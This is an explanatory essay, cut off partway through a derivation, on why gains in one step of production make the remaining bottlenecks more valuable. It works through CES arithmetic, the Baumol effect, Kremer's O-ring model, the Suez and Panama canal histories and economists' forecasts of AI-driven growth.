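# Why gains in one part of an economy make the remaining bottlenecks more costly, and what this means for AI and growth

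## Why output is held back by the slowest step

In economics, a bottleneck is a necessary step or input that is scarce enough to limit output. If one step in making a product keeps getting faster, output rises by less and less because the other steps still run at their old pace. Meanwhile, speeding up the remaining slow steps becomes more valuable. Economists have used this effect to explain why concerts and schooling keep getting more expensive, and why the richest countries produce fifty times as much per person as the poorest. More recently, they have used it to ask how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could make an economy grow.

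Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ widely. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with electricity, computers and the internet. Jones and Tonetti (2026) survey forecasts for AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade. At the high end, in several papers, growth becomes explosive, which usually means that output grows by roughly 20 to 30% a year or more. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about whether the work AI does badly will be a bottleneck for the work it does well.

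### How tasks combine

A task is one step in producing a good or service. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines can do any task, and they define automation as the shift of a task from people to machines. Within a task, people and machines are interchangeable. Grain threshed by farmhands makes the same bread as grain threshed by a combine harvester. It is much harder to substitute one task for another. For example, extra threshing can't make up for a field that nobody sowed.

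Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs in use changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Identical bolts from two suppliers have a very high σ, because buyers will all switch to a supplier that is slightly cheaper. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero. Inputs with a σ below one are complements, which means that no amount of one can fully replace the other, and that having more of one raises the value of the other enough to increase the other's share of spending.

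The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it (strictly, the extra output per unit from a very small addition). Its cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If every input earns its marginal product, as in the textbook case of competitive markets, then an input's cost share equals its quantity times its marginal product, divided by output.

The standard way to put all this into one formula is the constant-elasticity production function, usually CES for short. For output Y from two tasks, done in quantities a and b, with weights w and 1 − w for their importance, it is:

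Y = [ w · a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · b^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula raises each quantity to a power that depends on σ, takes the weighted average, then undoes the power. When σ is below one, the power is negative, so the formula averages something like reciprocals. The reciprocal of a huge quantity is close to zero, so an abundant input adds almost nothing to the average, and output depends mostly on the scarce one.

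Now give the two tasks equal weight and set σ to 1/2. The power is −1, and the formula shrinks to:

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

With a = b = 1, output Y is 1. The marginal product of b is 0.5 × (Y/b)² = 0.5, and each task accounts for half of the cost.

Suppose a machine raises a to 10 while b stays at 1. The bottom of the fraction becomes 0.05 + 0.5, and output is 1.82, so a tenfold gain in half of the work raises output by 82%. The marginal product of b rises from 0.5 to 1.65, while that of a falls to about 0.017. The ten units of a together now earn a tenth of what the single unit of b earns, and b's cost share rises from 50% to 91%.

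Another doubling of a, from 10 to 20, would add only 0.09 to output. Doubling b instead would add 1.52, and before the machine arrived the same doubling of b would have added just 0.33. This is the sense in which progress on one task raises the reward for progress on the other. (Nor does b hold the role of bottleneck for good. Push b to 100 with a still at 10, and a becomes the step that holds output back.)

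If a grows without limit while b stays at 1, the term 0.5/a approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Even unlimited improvement in half of the work at most doubles output. The ceiling is 2b, so only growth in b can raise it. The Gradient's essay gives the example of an economy that produces think-pieces and buildings, in which AI speeds up the writing a hundredfold and the economy perhaps doubles. With a = 100, the formula above gives 1.98.

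These results depend on σ. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a product (with equal weights, √(ab)), and when σ is above 1, the abundant input can make up for the scarce one. In the table, b is always 1.

| σ | a | Output | Marginal product of b | Cost share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1/2 | no limit | 2 | 2 | 100% |
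| 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% |
| 2 | 100 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |

When the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but the slow task still holds it back, so output grows only as the square root of a. When σ is 2, the economy could still produce something without any of b, which is impossible when σ is 1 or less.

In the table, the marginal product of b rises as a grows in every case, even when σ is 2. So a firm can't tell whether its output faces a ceiling just from seeing its slow step become more valuable. That step's share of costs is a better clue, because it rises towards 100% when σ is below one, stays constant when σ is one, and falls when σ is above one. The value of σ for real kinds of work has to be measured, and economists disagree about it.

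### A higher value and a higher price

"More costly" covers two different effects, which discussions of bottlenecks often run together. The first is the rise in value calculated above, where an extra unit of b used to add 0.5 to output and now adds 1.65. It comes from the way the tasks fit together, and it would hold in a workshop with a single owner and no wages or prices. The second is a rise in price that comes from the labour market.

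The economists William Baumol and William Bowen came upon the price effect while studying why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. In *Performing Arts* (1966), they attributed this to the technology of the arts. Productivity (output per hour of work) had risen by roughly 2% a year across the economy for half a century, but live performance had little room for labour-saving inventions. Their famous example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert string quartet, which takes four players a total of three hours of labour, and nobody has found a way to perform it with much less.

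But the players' pay can't stay the same, because people who might have become violinists would then take jobs where pay had risen. Orchestras therefore have to raise wages roughly in step with other employers, even though they get no more music per hour. The full wage increase adds to the cost of a performance, whereas in a factory higher output per worker offsets it.

The Baumol effect is the tendency of costs and prices to rise in sectors that cannot easily take up new technology, relative to sectors that can (Gray 2018, *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*). The economist Alex Tabarrok illustrated it with a Beethoven quartet, in a passage reproduced in Inside the Arts' *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease*. A performance takes 2.66 hours of labour, which was worth about $3 at the average hourly wage of 1826, $1.14, and is worth about $70 at a wage of $26.44. The quartet has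 not become more expensive in hours of work, but its price has risen because an hour of work now produces so much more elsewhere. Tabarrok disliked the effect's common name, "cost disease", for this reason, and "Baumol effect" is the neutral term.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a model of a whole economy. He divided activities into "progressive" ones, where output per hour keeps growing, and "nonprogressive" ones, where it rises only occasionally. He attributed this division to the role labour plays in each activity, rather than to historical accident. People who buy an air conditioner neither know nor care how many hours of labour went into it, so the maker can reduce them. In teaching, people judge quality largely by how much labour each pupil receives, so a class of 50 worries parents. Baumol's most extreme example was a half-hour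 horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of players' time that audiences would not want reduced. He described the difference between activities as a matter of degree, since recordings and broadcasts had already become close substitutes for live concerts, with very large gains in productivity.

Baumol's 1967 view that class size has a limit is a judgement about what buyers will accept as well as what machines can do. He allowed that a "complete revolution" in teaching could change that limit.

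In the model, labour is the only cost, and both sectors pay the same wage, which rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. If wages and productivity there both grow 2% a year, unit costs there stay flat. In the nonprogressive sector, where productivity doesn't grow, unit costs rise 2% a year without limit. The assumption about wage growth affects only the general price level. At any rate of wage growth, the relative cost of the two products would still depend on the relative productivity of the two workforces.

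What happens next depends on buyers. Where they can do without the product, they buy less of it, and Baumol pointed to hand-made pottery and to the great houses that even wealthy families had stopped wanting to run. Where they will not do without it, as with schooling or retailing, the sector keeps its place in total output only by drawing in more and more of the workforce, and this slows the whole economy down. If the two sectors keep their outputs in a fixed ratio, Baumol showed, total output grows at the rate

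r / (1 + K · e^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is time in years, and K is the number of workers in the nonprogressive sector for each worker in the progressive one at the start. Take r as 2% and K as 1, so that the workforce begins evenly split. Growth starts at 1% a year. After a century it is down to about 0.24%, and 88% of workers are in the nonprogressive sector.

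As productivity in the improving sector grows without limit, that economy's output approaches twice its starting level, as in the two-task example. The formula from that example, 1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b), also gives the output of an economy that must keep its two products in a fixed ratio and can move workers freely between them. If workers could not move, the fixed ratio would keep output from rising at all. Moving them lets output rise, but only up to that limit.

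Baumol's examples also show that a product can be expensive without being a bottleneck. Hand-made pottery grew very expensive and buyers turned away, but no other industry slowed down for lack of it. Conversely, an office that approves building plans may charge a modest fee and pay ordinary salaries, yet speeding it up can be very valuable because a month's delay there leaves a whole site idle. So when the price of a service climbs for decades, that is decent evidence that its productivity lags behind the rest of the economy, but it doesn't show whether the service is holding back output elsewhere.

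### O-rings and weak links

Baumol's slow sectors are slow because the labour is the product. Michael Kremer reached a similar conclusion by considering how one faulty part can ruin the whole. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Kremer argued that much ordinary production is like this. A garment with a slight flaw sells at half price, and a firm with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

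In his model a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill q at a task is the fraction of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does it. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five. Leaving out capital, which enters in the ordinary way, expected output is:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, a failure anywhere spoils the work done everywhere else. Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot stand in for quality within one chain of production, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

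If a product depends on five tasks, each with q at 0.9, it keeps 59% of its full value (0.9⁵). Perfecting one task raises that to 66%, a gain of about 6.6 percentage points. Perfecting the others in turn adds about 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10 points. The last improvement adds about 50% more value than the first because the other four tasks no longer reduce the product's value.

Mathematically, this property is a positive cross derivative, meaning that the marginal product of skill in one task rises with skill in the others. Kremer predicted that a firm with excellent people in every other task will bid the most for a good worker in the remaining task, because it has the most to lose from a poor hire. Skilled workers therefore end up working with each other. He offered this as one reason why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

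Unlike the CES example, Kremer's formula has a ceiling only because q cannot exceed one, the value for never making a mistake. A product of skills otherwise behaves like the σ = 1 case, where output has no ceiling if the inputs can grow forever. So if a machine performs four of five tasks flawlessly, the fifth still limits output, much as the slower task does when a machine is infinitely fast in the example with a and b.

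Multiplication also works in the other direction, and Kremer used this to explain why poor countries are so poor. Suppose all the economy's workers become half as skilled at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Production falls by 75%, and so does the marginal product of skill in every other task, which weakens the incentive to go to school for any of them. A bottleneck raises the reward for the missing skill and lowers the reward for all the others.

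Kremer doubted that the high reward for fixing a bottleneck would always draw in enough supply. Markets may not fix a bottleneck in something that governments mostly provide, such as police protection, electricity or roads. Firms can try to supply the missing input themselves. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was barred from importing it, the company arranged its own beef production. But a firm that does more of the steps itself has more places where something can go wrong. In Kremer's account, trade restrictions do so much damage because they stop firms from importing inputs that are missing or poor at home.

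*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) traces this multiplying mechanism to a 1957 paper by William Shockley on the productivity of researchers. The mechanism lacked a parameter for how strongly one failure drags down the rest, and Charles Jones (the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) supplied one in a 2011 paper.

Like Kremer, Jones wanted to explain the fifty-fold gap in income between the United States and countries such as Ethiopia and Tanzania. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2010, the version on his website) uses sock-making as an example. Instructions for making socks are of little use if the knitting machines cannot enter the country, the power keeps failing, spare parts are months away, or nobody knows who will buy the socks. Because electricity is a poor replacement for transport or thread, Jones combined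 a firm's inputs using the CES function and assumed an elasticity of substitution below one.

In that setting CES is a family of averages. The ordinary average is at one end, where a strong input offsets a weak one. As σ falls, the average moves closer to the weakest input, and at σ = 0 it equals the weakest input. The example with a and b uses the harmonic mean, which lies between these two. Economists now use "weak links" to mean essential tasks whose low output holds down the output of the whole.

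Jones added a second mechanism, which is that sectors buy from one another. It is separate from complementarity, since either can exist without the other. If power stations work badly, electricity costs more, which reduces output in banking and construction, which makes it harder to finance and build the next dam. Gains spread the same way. Firms spend about half the value of what they produce on goods and services from other firms, so the effect is strong. In Jones's simplest calculation, with standard assumptions about capital, doubling productivity multiplies income by 2.8 without these purchases and by 8 with them.

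Jones found the effects of complementarity hard to quantify, "often turning out to be smaller than one might have expected", because substitution partly offset them. He thought a single missing input seldom makes a project fail in a rich country, because there are enough substitutes, whereas any one of several problems can do so in a poor country. A frontier economy that adopts AI starts with most of its inputs working well and many ways to replace one that fails. The production function does not show which of its tasks have no substitutes.

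## What the Suez and Panama Canals show

The Suez and Panama Canals illustrate how the value of a bottleneck rises and what stops it from rising further. The substitutes for a canal are other routes, which are easier to picture than the substitutes in a production function. The Suez Canal, in Egypt, joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, so ships between Europe and Asia can avoid the long route around the Cape of Good Hope in southern Africa. The Panama Canal joins the Atlantic to the Pacific. Both are chokepoints, narrow passages through which much shipping must pass. Over the past century and a half, people have opened, widened, blocked and rationed them, and economists have measured some of what followed.

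### A ship's days at sea and in port

Suppose a ship spends 30 days at sea and 10 days in port on every trip. Each trip takes 40 days, so the ship makes about 9.1 trips a year. If a canal halves the time at sea, each trip takes 25 days and the ship makes 14.6 trips a year. The number of trips rises by only 60%, because loading and unloading still take 10 days.

If the port then buys better cranes and halves the ship's time there to 5 days, the ship can make 18.25 trips a year through the canal instead of 14.6, a gain of 3.65. Without the canal, the same cranes would raise the number from 9.1 to 10.4, a gain of 1.3. The cranes save five days either way, but that is a fifth of the 25-day trip through the canal and only an eighth of the 40-day trip without it.

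| Days at sea | Port's share of the trip | Trips a year | Extra trips from halving port time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 40% | 14.6 | 3.65 |
| 7.5 | 57% | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 36.5 | 36.5 |

In the last row the ship crosses the ocean instantly and still can't make more than 36.5 trips a year.

This is the production function with σ at 1/2. Let a be the speed of the crossing and b the speed of the port, both starting at 1. A trip takes 30/a + 10/b days, so:

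Trips a year = 365 / (30/a + 10/b) = 9.125 / (0.75/a + 0.25/b)

The last fraction's denominator is the same weighted average of reciprocals as before, but the weights are now three quarters and one quarter, the shares of the original trip. The port's cost share is its share of the trip's days.

σ is above zero, even though every trip needs exactly one crossing and one port call, because the ship's time can shift between sea and port. Days saved at sea go into extra trips, and the ship spends part of each extra trip in port, much as workers in Baumol's model move into the sector whose productivity has stalled.

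The limit is stricter where time can't move like this. Suppose four of these ships share a port with a single berth, and each occupies it for 10 days per call. The berth can take 36.5 ships a year. Before the canal, the four ships make exactly 36.5 port calls a year between them, so with good timing none has to wait. After the canal they could make 58.4 trips, but the berth still takes only 36.5 ships, so they spend the days saved at sea waiting at anchor and make no extra trips. A second berth, which would have added no trips before the canal, would now add almost 22 a year.

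The economist Tyler Cowen applied the general argument to AI in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that additional intelligence is worth less as intelligence becomes abundant. The gains from faster crossings shrink in the same way in the table, where the first halving of the time at sea raises the number of trips by 60% and the second raises it by 43%.

### Trade after the canals opened

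The Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1869. It cut the distance between Europe and Asia by 43%, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does the expansion of the Suez Canal tell us* (2015). The Panama Canal formally opened in August 1914, but landslides and the First World War delayed its full opening to commercial traffic until July 1920.

Hugot and Umana Dajud (2016), in *Trade Costs and the Suez and Panama Canals*, estimated how both openings affected trade and income across many countries. They used a gravity equation, the standard statistical model of trade, in which two countries trade more the larger their economies are and less the farther apart they lie. Researchers usually estimate the effect of distance by comparing near pairs of countries with far ones, which overstates the effect of shipping because neighbours also tend to share languages and tastes. Hugot and Umana Dajud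 instead compared each pair's trade before and after a canal changed the sea distance between them.

A 1% shorter sea route was associated with about 0.7% more trade around the opening of the Suez Canal and about 0.95% more around the opening of the Panama Canal. The margins of error are wide. For a smaller set of trading pairs with complete records, the Panama figure was 2.7%.

To find the effect on whole countries, researchers simulated the world without the Suez Canal in 1879 and without the Panama Canal in 1929, then compared each simulation with the real world in that year.

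| Country | Canal | Change in total trade | Change in real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| British India | Suez | +41% | +0.83% |
| Japan | Suez | +15% | +0.11% |
| Britain | Suez | +5.9% | +0.20% |
| El Salvador | Panama | +41% | +1.41% |
| Ecuador | Panama | +31% | +1.31% |
| Peru | Panama | +16% | +1.21% |
| Chile | Panama | +12% | +0.35% |
| United States | Panama | +0.15% | 0.00% |

In British India, trade rose by 41% and income by less than 1%. In the model, the income gain depends on how far a country shifts its spending from home goods to imports, and in British India the share spent on home goods fell by only about 1.7%. Most of what people there bought was not imported. With another plausible value for how readily buyers switch between countries' goods, the income gains are about half as large. The canal brought Britain and India 8,803 km closer. The longer route round the Cape had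 been a serious bottleneck for trade between them, but a small one for the Indian economy.

The reduction in distance was even smaller worldwide. Weighted by trade, Suez shortened the average sea route by 4.2% in 1871, and Panama by 0.3% in 1921.

The estimated gain of zero for the United States is probably too low, because the data cover only trade between countries and omit cargo shipped from one American coast to the other. Hugot and Umana Dajud cite an earlier estimate by Noel Maurer and Carlos Yu that put the American gain at between 0.14% and 0.76% of GDP, depending on the year.

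Some of the gain went to countries that had paid nothing. An article published by CEPR, a network of economists, describes how the Panama Canal gave Canadian producers a cheap route that was open all year, when long distances and winter weather made shipping across North America expensive. Because the tolls only covered maintenance, the canal was worth far more to its users than they paid, as with the office in the earlier example that charges little to approve building plans.

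### Where the limit moved next

As ships grew, the industry came to see the canals themselves as a hindrance to trade, as S&P Global noted shortly before Egypt and Panama finished enlarging them. Egypt opened a second lane at Suez in 2015 for $8 billion. According to the World Economic Forum, it was supposed to raise capacity from 50 ships a day to 97 and cut waiting times from 18 hours to 11. Panama opened the larger Neopanamax locks in 2016.

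*Trade from Space*, a study based on the movements of container ships, used the enlargement of the Panama Canal as a natural experiment. Trade between pairs of countries that use the canal rose by 9 to 10%. Panama alone paid for the enlargement, but many countries shared the welfare gains.

A larger lock does not help a ship that is too deep for the harbour at its destination. Until the new locks were planned, ports had little reason to deepen their harbours for ships that could not reach them. Ports from Georgia to New York then took on major dredging and refitting work to prepare for the bigger ships, as Fortune (2016) reported when the locks were about to open. These harbours correspond to the port in the voyage example.

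The Panama Canal Authority, the state body that runs the canal, forecast that revenue would grow eightfold after the enlargement, from $2.6 billion in 2014, Fortune reported. In the year to September 2026, revenue reached a record $6.6 billion, according to Teleamazonas' *Aumenta tránsito de buques por Canal de Panamá debido a las lluvias* (2026). That is about two and a half times the 2014 figure, before allowing for inflation.

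By then the canal faced a limit that larger locks could not remove. Panama's locks use fresh water to lift ships over the isthmus, and every passage takes millions of litres from two artificial lakes, Gatún and Alajuela. MarineLink's *What El Niño's Return Means for Panama Canal Transits* (2026) explains that the Suez Canal does not need fresh water to move ships. During El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, the winds that bring rain to Panama can weaken. When the lakes run low, the canal authority has to let through fewer ships, or ships that sit less deep in the water.

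### Eight years without Suez

A canal closure shows how much a bottleneck costs when it suddenly gets worse. Egypt closed the Suez Canal on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, and reopened it on 5 June 1975. Hardly anyone expected the closure. Ships normally pass through in less than a day, but the closure trapped fifteen cargo ships in the canal for the full eight years.

*Distance, Trade, and Income* (Feyrer, 2009) treated the Suez closure as a natural experiment because, for most countries, it lengthened sea routes and changed little else. The study left out the countries that had fought, their neighbours and oil exporters. Weighted by trade, routes became about 31% longer for Pakistan and India, 24% for Kenya, 3% for Britain and less than 1% for the United States.

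Trade between two countries fell by about 0.5% for every 1% of added distance, over about three years. Feyrer used the lost trade to estimate that a 1% fall in trade lowered income per head by roughly 0.25%, after a further three to four years. At these rates, a country whose routes became 30% longer would lose about 12% of its trade and 3% of its income per head. His regressions on whole countries imply an income loss of about 6%, with a wide margin of error.

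Hugot and Umana Dajud think the effect was much smaller. They ran Feyrer's equation on a sample about four times as large and got weaker effects (0.19 instead of 0.27, and 0.24 instead of 0.46 for pairs with complete records). They then added a control for how well placed each country is to trade with everyone else. This partly determines how much India trades with Britain, for example, and the closure changed it too. Feyrer left out this control because it would have removed the variation he needed to study income. With it, the effect drops to about 0.15, so a 30% longer route reduces trade by about 4%. Their preferred version of this estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, although another version, at 0.17, is.

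The lower figure is the better guide to how trade between two particular countries responds to distance. It is less useful for estimating the total loss to a country like India, because the control removes any effect the closure had on all of India's trade at once.

Even Feyrer's larger estimate is below the 0.7 that Hugot and Umana Dajud found around the opening in 1869. An extra thousand kilometres at sea seems to have mattered less by 1967. Feyrer mentions the growth of air freight as one possible reason trade responded less to the reopening than to the closure. Hugot and Umana Dajud also found that, between 1958 and 2012, distance held back trade more when oil was expensive. A 10% rise in the real price of oil went with a 1.2% rise in the effect of distance.

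### Rationing at Panama

In 2023 and 2024, a drought forced the Panama Canal Authority to cut daily passages from a normal average of about 36 to 22. MarineLink describes ships that waited for weeks and bidding wars that reached millions of dollars.

Some ship owners found a partial way round. The container ship *Ever Max*, which can carry more than 8,650 containers, unloaded 700, sent them across Panama by rail and reloaded them on the other coast, according to the Baker Institute's *Supply Chain Alternatives for Ocean Shipping*. This was expensive, and the cost of shipping a container from Asia to the American East Coast rose by more than a third within weeks, to about $2,400.

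The 2026 prices were more surprising because they rose while the canal was busy. Ships can book a passage in advance at a published toll, and the authority auctions some slots to those that arrive without a booking. ABC Color's *El costo de los tránsitos de última hora por el Canal* (2026) reports an average auction price of about $55,000 from October 2025 to February 2026. In April a ship carrying liquefied petroleum gas paid $4 million for a slot, and two oil tankers paid $3 million each. La Prensa's *Naviera surcoreana paga $5.3 millones en subasta para cruzar el Canal* (2026) reports that in August the South Korean company SK Shipping paid a record $5.3 million to get its gas carrier *G. Spirit* through. According to Chirls's *$5.3 million a new record for Panama Canal transit* (2026), the bid was only part of what the passage cost.

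These record bids came before the authority capped daily passages in September. The canal handled up to 41 ships a day in the second quarter of 2026. In the nine months to June, passages rose by 5.2% and revenue by 17%, although the ordinary toll did not change.

Much of the pressure came from demand. The Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, was closed, Asian buyers wanted more American oil and gas, and the Red Sea remained disrupted, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Canal Auction Prices Soar as Wait Builds and Water Level Falls*. LaRocco (2026) reported in *Panama Canal Chief* that the head of the canal authority also pointed to a surge in ships without reservations.

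Supply also played some part. In late July there were reports that the authority would suspend some of its last-minute auction slots, and shipowners knew that limits on draft, the depth of a ship's hull below the waterline, would tighten from late August.

The size of the rise in ordinary auction prices is less clear than the records suggest. The authority told reporters in August that recent averages were about three times the winter level, which would be around $165,000. Argus, a price-reporting firm cited by The Maritime Executive, put the average bid for the Neopanamax locks at $2.5 million. The two figures can't describe the same auctions, and the Argus figure covers only the larger locks.

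The authority had promised not to limit passages, but it reversed itself on 20 August, as CNA's *Panama Canal to cap daily transits, anticipating severe El Nino* (2026) reported. From early September it gradually cut daily passages from 36 to 32. After some rain it allowed 33, then 34 from mid-November. Even so, the canal carried a record 521 million tonnes of cargo in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September.

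November was then the driest in the canal's records. By the 27th, 84 mm of rain had fallen on its watershed, against an average of 375 mm, according to La República's *El fenómeno de El Niño provoca nuevas restricciones en el Canal* (2026). The authority responded by lowering the maximum draft in the larger locks from 50 feet to 49, effective 27 December 2026, so some ships must carry less. It expected to return to 32 passages a day in January or February 2027. The draft limit could fall to 44 feet by the end of the dry season, which could last until May.

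### The price of the way round

A canal is a bottleneck with a known alternative, and the cost of that alternative limits what shipowners will pay to use the canal. The invented ship makes 14.6 trips a year through the canal and 9.1 round the Cape. If each trip earns $1 million after running costs and before any toll, then at a toll of $375,000 the ship earns about $9.1 million a year by either route. At a higher toll, its owner would earn more by going round the Cape.

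The most a shipowner will pay to use the canal is the number of days saved divided by the length of the longer trip, multiplied by what a trip earns. Here that is 15/40 of $1 million, or $375,000. Counting the extra fuel for the longer route would raise the figure. If ports halve the time they take to handle a ship, the limit rises to 15/35 of $1 million, or about $429,000, so better cranes and the canal each make the other more valuable. If the earnings from each trip triple, so does the limit. A rush of Asian orders for American gas can therefore raise the price of a canal slot even when the number of slots stays the same.

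The real detours are of similar length. Sailing round the Cape of Good Hope instead of through Suez adds about 9,000 km and 10 days, according to the Australian news site Crikey, which put the Suez toll at up to $700,000 a ship in 2021. At the top toll, an owner pays $70,000 for each day saved, minus the savings on fuel.

Ships can also wait. In 2021 a stranded ship blocked the Suez Canal for seven days. A ship already at the entrance did better to wait than to spend an extra ten days at sea, but nobody could know at the start how long the blockage would last.

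In August 2026, ships without a booking waited an average of just under eight days at the Panama Canal's Pacific entrance. The container ship *Seaspan Benefactor* bid nearly $4 million to skip the queue, or about $500,000 for each day of the average wait. It's hard to see how the ship's running costs alone could justify that, so lateness itself must have been expensive. The ship was back at the canal for a return passage three weeks later, so a delay might have disrupted that crossing too. For the gas carriers, the canal authority's explanation was that many energy cargoes have contractual delivery windows, and missing one can cost far more than an auction bid.

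The canals are also alternatives to each other. From Shanghai, a ship can reach the American East Coast through either, and Panama saves about a week, according to the blog econlife (2023). A container bound for the middle of the United States can also land in Los Angeles and go east by train. Each of these routes lowers the maximum toll a canal can charge, as long as the route is open.

The cost of a detour depends on how many other ships are taking it, and in recent years several shipping chokepoints have been disrupted at once. Since late 2023, attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea, the southern approach to Suez, have led owners to send ships round Africa. Panama's drought overlapped with the first months of those diversions. In 2026, with the Red Sea still disrupted, problems at Hormuz pushed more traffic towards Panama, and by August some ships that would normally have used Panama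 were going round Africa.

The owners can also widen a canal if they have a few years and enough money, as Egypt and Panama have done. New routes to rival both canals are much further off, and the Lowy Institute's *Beyond Panama and Suez* describes several proposals as a long way from being built.

All this helps explain why losing a canal would now do the world so little harm. Hugot and Umana Dajud simulated a 2012 closure of the Panama Canal, which would have forced ships to take longer routes. Using their estimate of how strongly distance affected trade that year, they found that the average country in the sample would have lost about 0.4% of its trade, Ecuador 6.7% and the United States 0.06%. With the larger distance effect common in other studies, Ecuador's loss would have been 15.6%.

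### From canals to tasks

The voyage arithmetic applies to any product that takes several steps to make. If AI halves the time a company takes to design a drug, a month saved in testing is then a larger share of the remaining time. The first saving is worth more if the people and equipment it frees can help with the next step. A software team that writes code faster can spend the extra hours reviewing it, just as a ship with a shorter voyage can spend more days in port. But if a laboratory has one licensed testing site, faster work in earlier steps only lengthens the queue, much as faster voyages do at a port with one berth.

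Like the price of passage through a canal, the price of a bottleneck task can rise steeply and then stop at the cost of a way around it. Nobody will pay more for a task than it costs to get the same result another way, or than the result is worth to them. A firm that finds human translators too expensive, for example, can accept a rougher machine translation. But for a task that the law reserves for a person, such as signing a death certificate, there may be no other way at any price.

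Panama's auctions also set a public price for one more unit of capacity, which most bottlenecks lack. A hospital doesn't auction its next free scanner, so when scanners become more valuable, the wait gets longer but the fee doesn't rise. Most ships at Panama are in the same position, because their toll stayed the same while the auction price of a slot rose more than tenfold.

Kremer's doubt that a high reward always gets a bottleneck fixed applies here too. Panama paid for its larger locks, and countries that spent nothing on them shared the gains, but Panama could still charge every ship that passed through. A regulator that doubles the speed of its approvals usually collects none of the benefit, so it has less reason to spend money on faster approvals.

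The comparison between canals and AI is weakest on scale. The Panama Canal carries roughly 3 to 5% of world trade, and ships can avoid it at a known cost. Paid human work accounts for more than half of income in most rich countries, and nobody yet knows how much of that work AI will leave undone or what it would cost to work around the gaps. The small effects on income of opening or closing a canal are therefore not evidence that bottlenecks in an AI economy would have small effects.

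## The case that tasks AI cannot do will slow growth

Economists cannot yet observe how much work AI will leave to people, but they can work out what would follow if it left a given amount. In a 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as a further stage of automation in an economy whose output depends on many tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one. According to Jones and Tonetti, whose own model builds on theirs, the paper concludes that bottlenecks may limit how much automation adds to growth, but that growth could still become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

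Growth could be slow even if AI becomes very good at the work it can do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration, because the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. He compares AI with computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

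American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones offers a reason in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the published Chinese version of the article. New ideas get harder to find within any one technology, so growth would have slowed if new technologies had not kept coming. If he is right, AI might only keep growth at 2% for a few more decades. Jones treats this as one extreme and rapid acceleration as the other, and he expects the outcome to fall between them.

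Jones now works for Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. According to the author's note in the same article, Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proof, and he went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to become a paid employee. *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, confirms that he joined The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The article and the March 2026 draft with Tonetti both predate the job.

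### What unlimited free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer the economy would become if AI did some of its tasks without limit and at no cost. The calculation uses two numbers, σ and the cost share of those tasks before the change, s.

Let a be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and b the output of all the others. Raising both sides of the CES formula to the power (σ−1)/σ gives:

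Y^((σ−1)/σ) = w · a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · b^((σ−1)/σ)

If every input is paid its marginal product, the two terms on the right are proportional to spending on the two groups of tasks, so the first is a fraction s of their total and the second is a fraction 1 − s.

Now let a grow without limit. With σ below one, the first term shrinks to zero, as it did in the two-task example. The second term doesn't change, so the total falls to 1 − s of its old size. Undoing the power turns this smaller total into a larger output:

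new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

We can check this formula with the earlier ship example. The ship spent three quarters of each trip at sea and σ was 1/2, so the exponent is 1, and an instant crossing should multiply the number of trips by 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4. The number of trips did rise fourfold, from 9.1 a year to 36.5.

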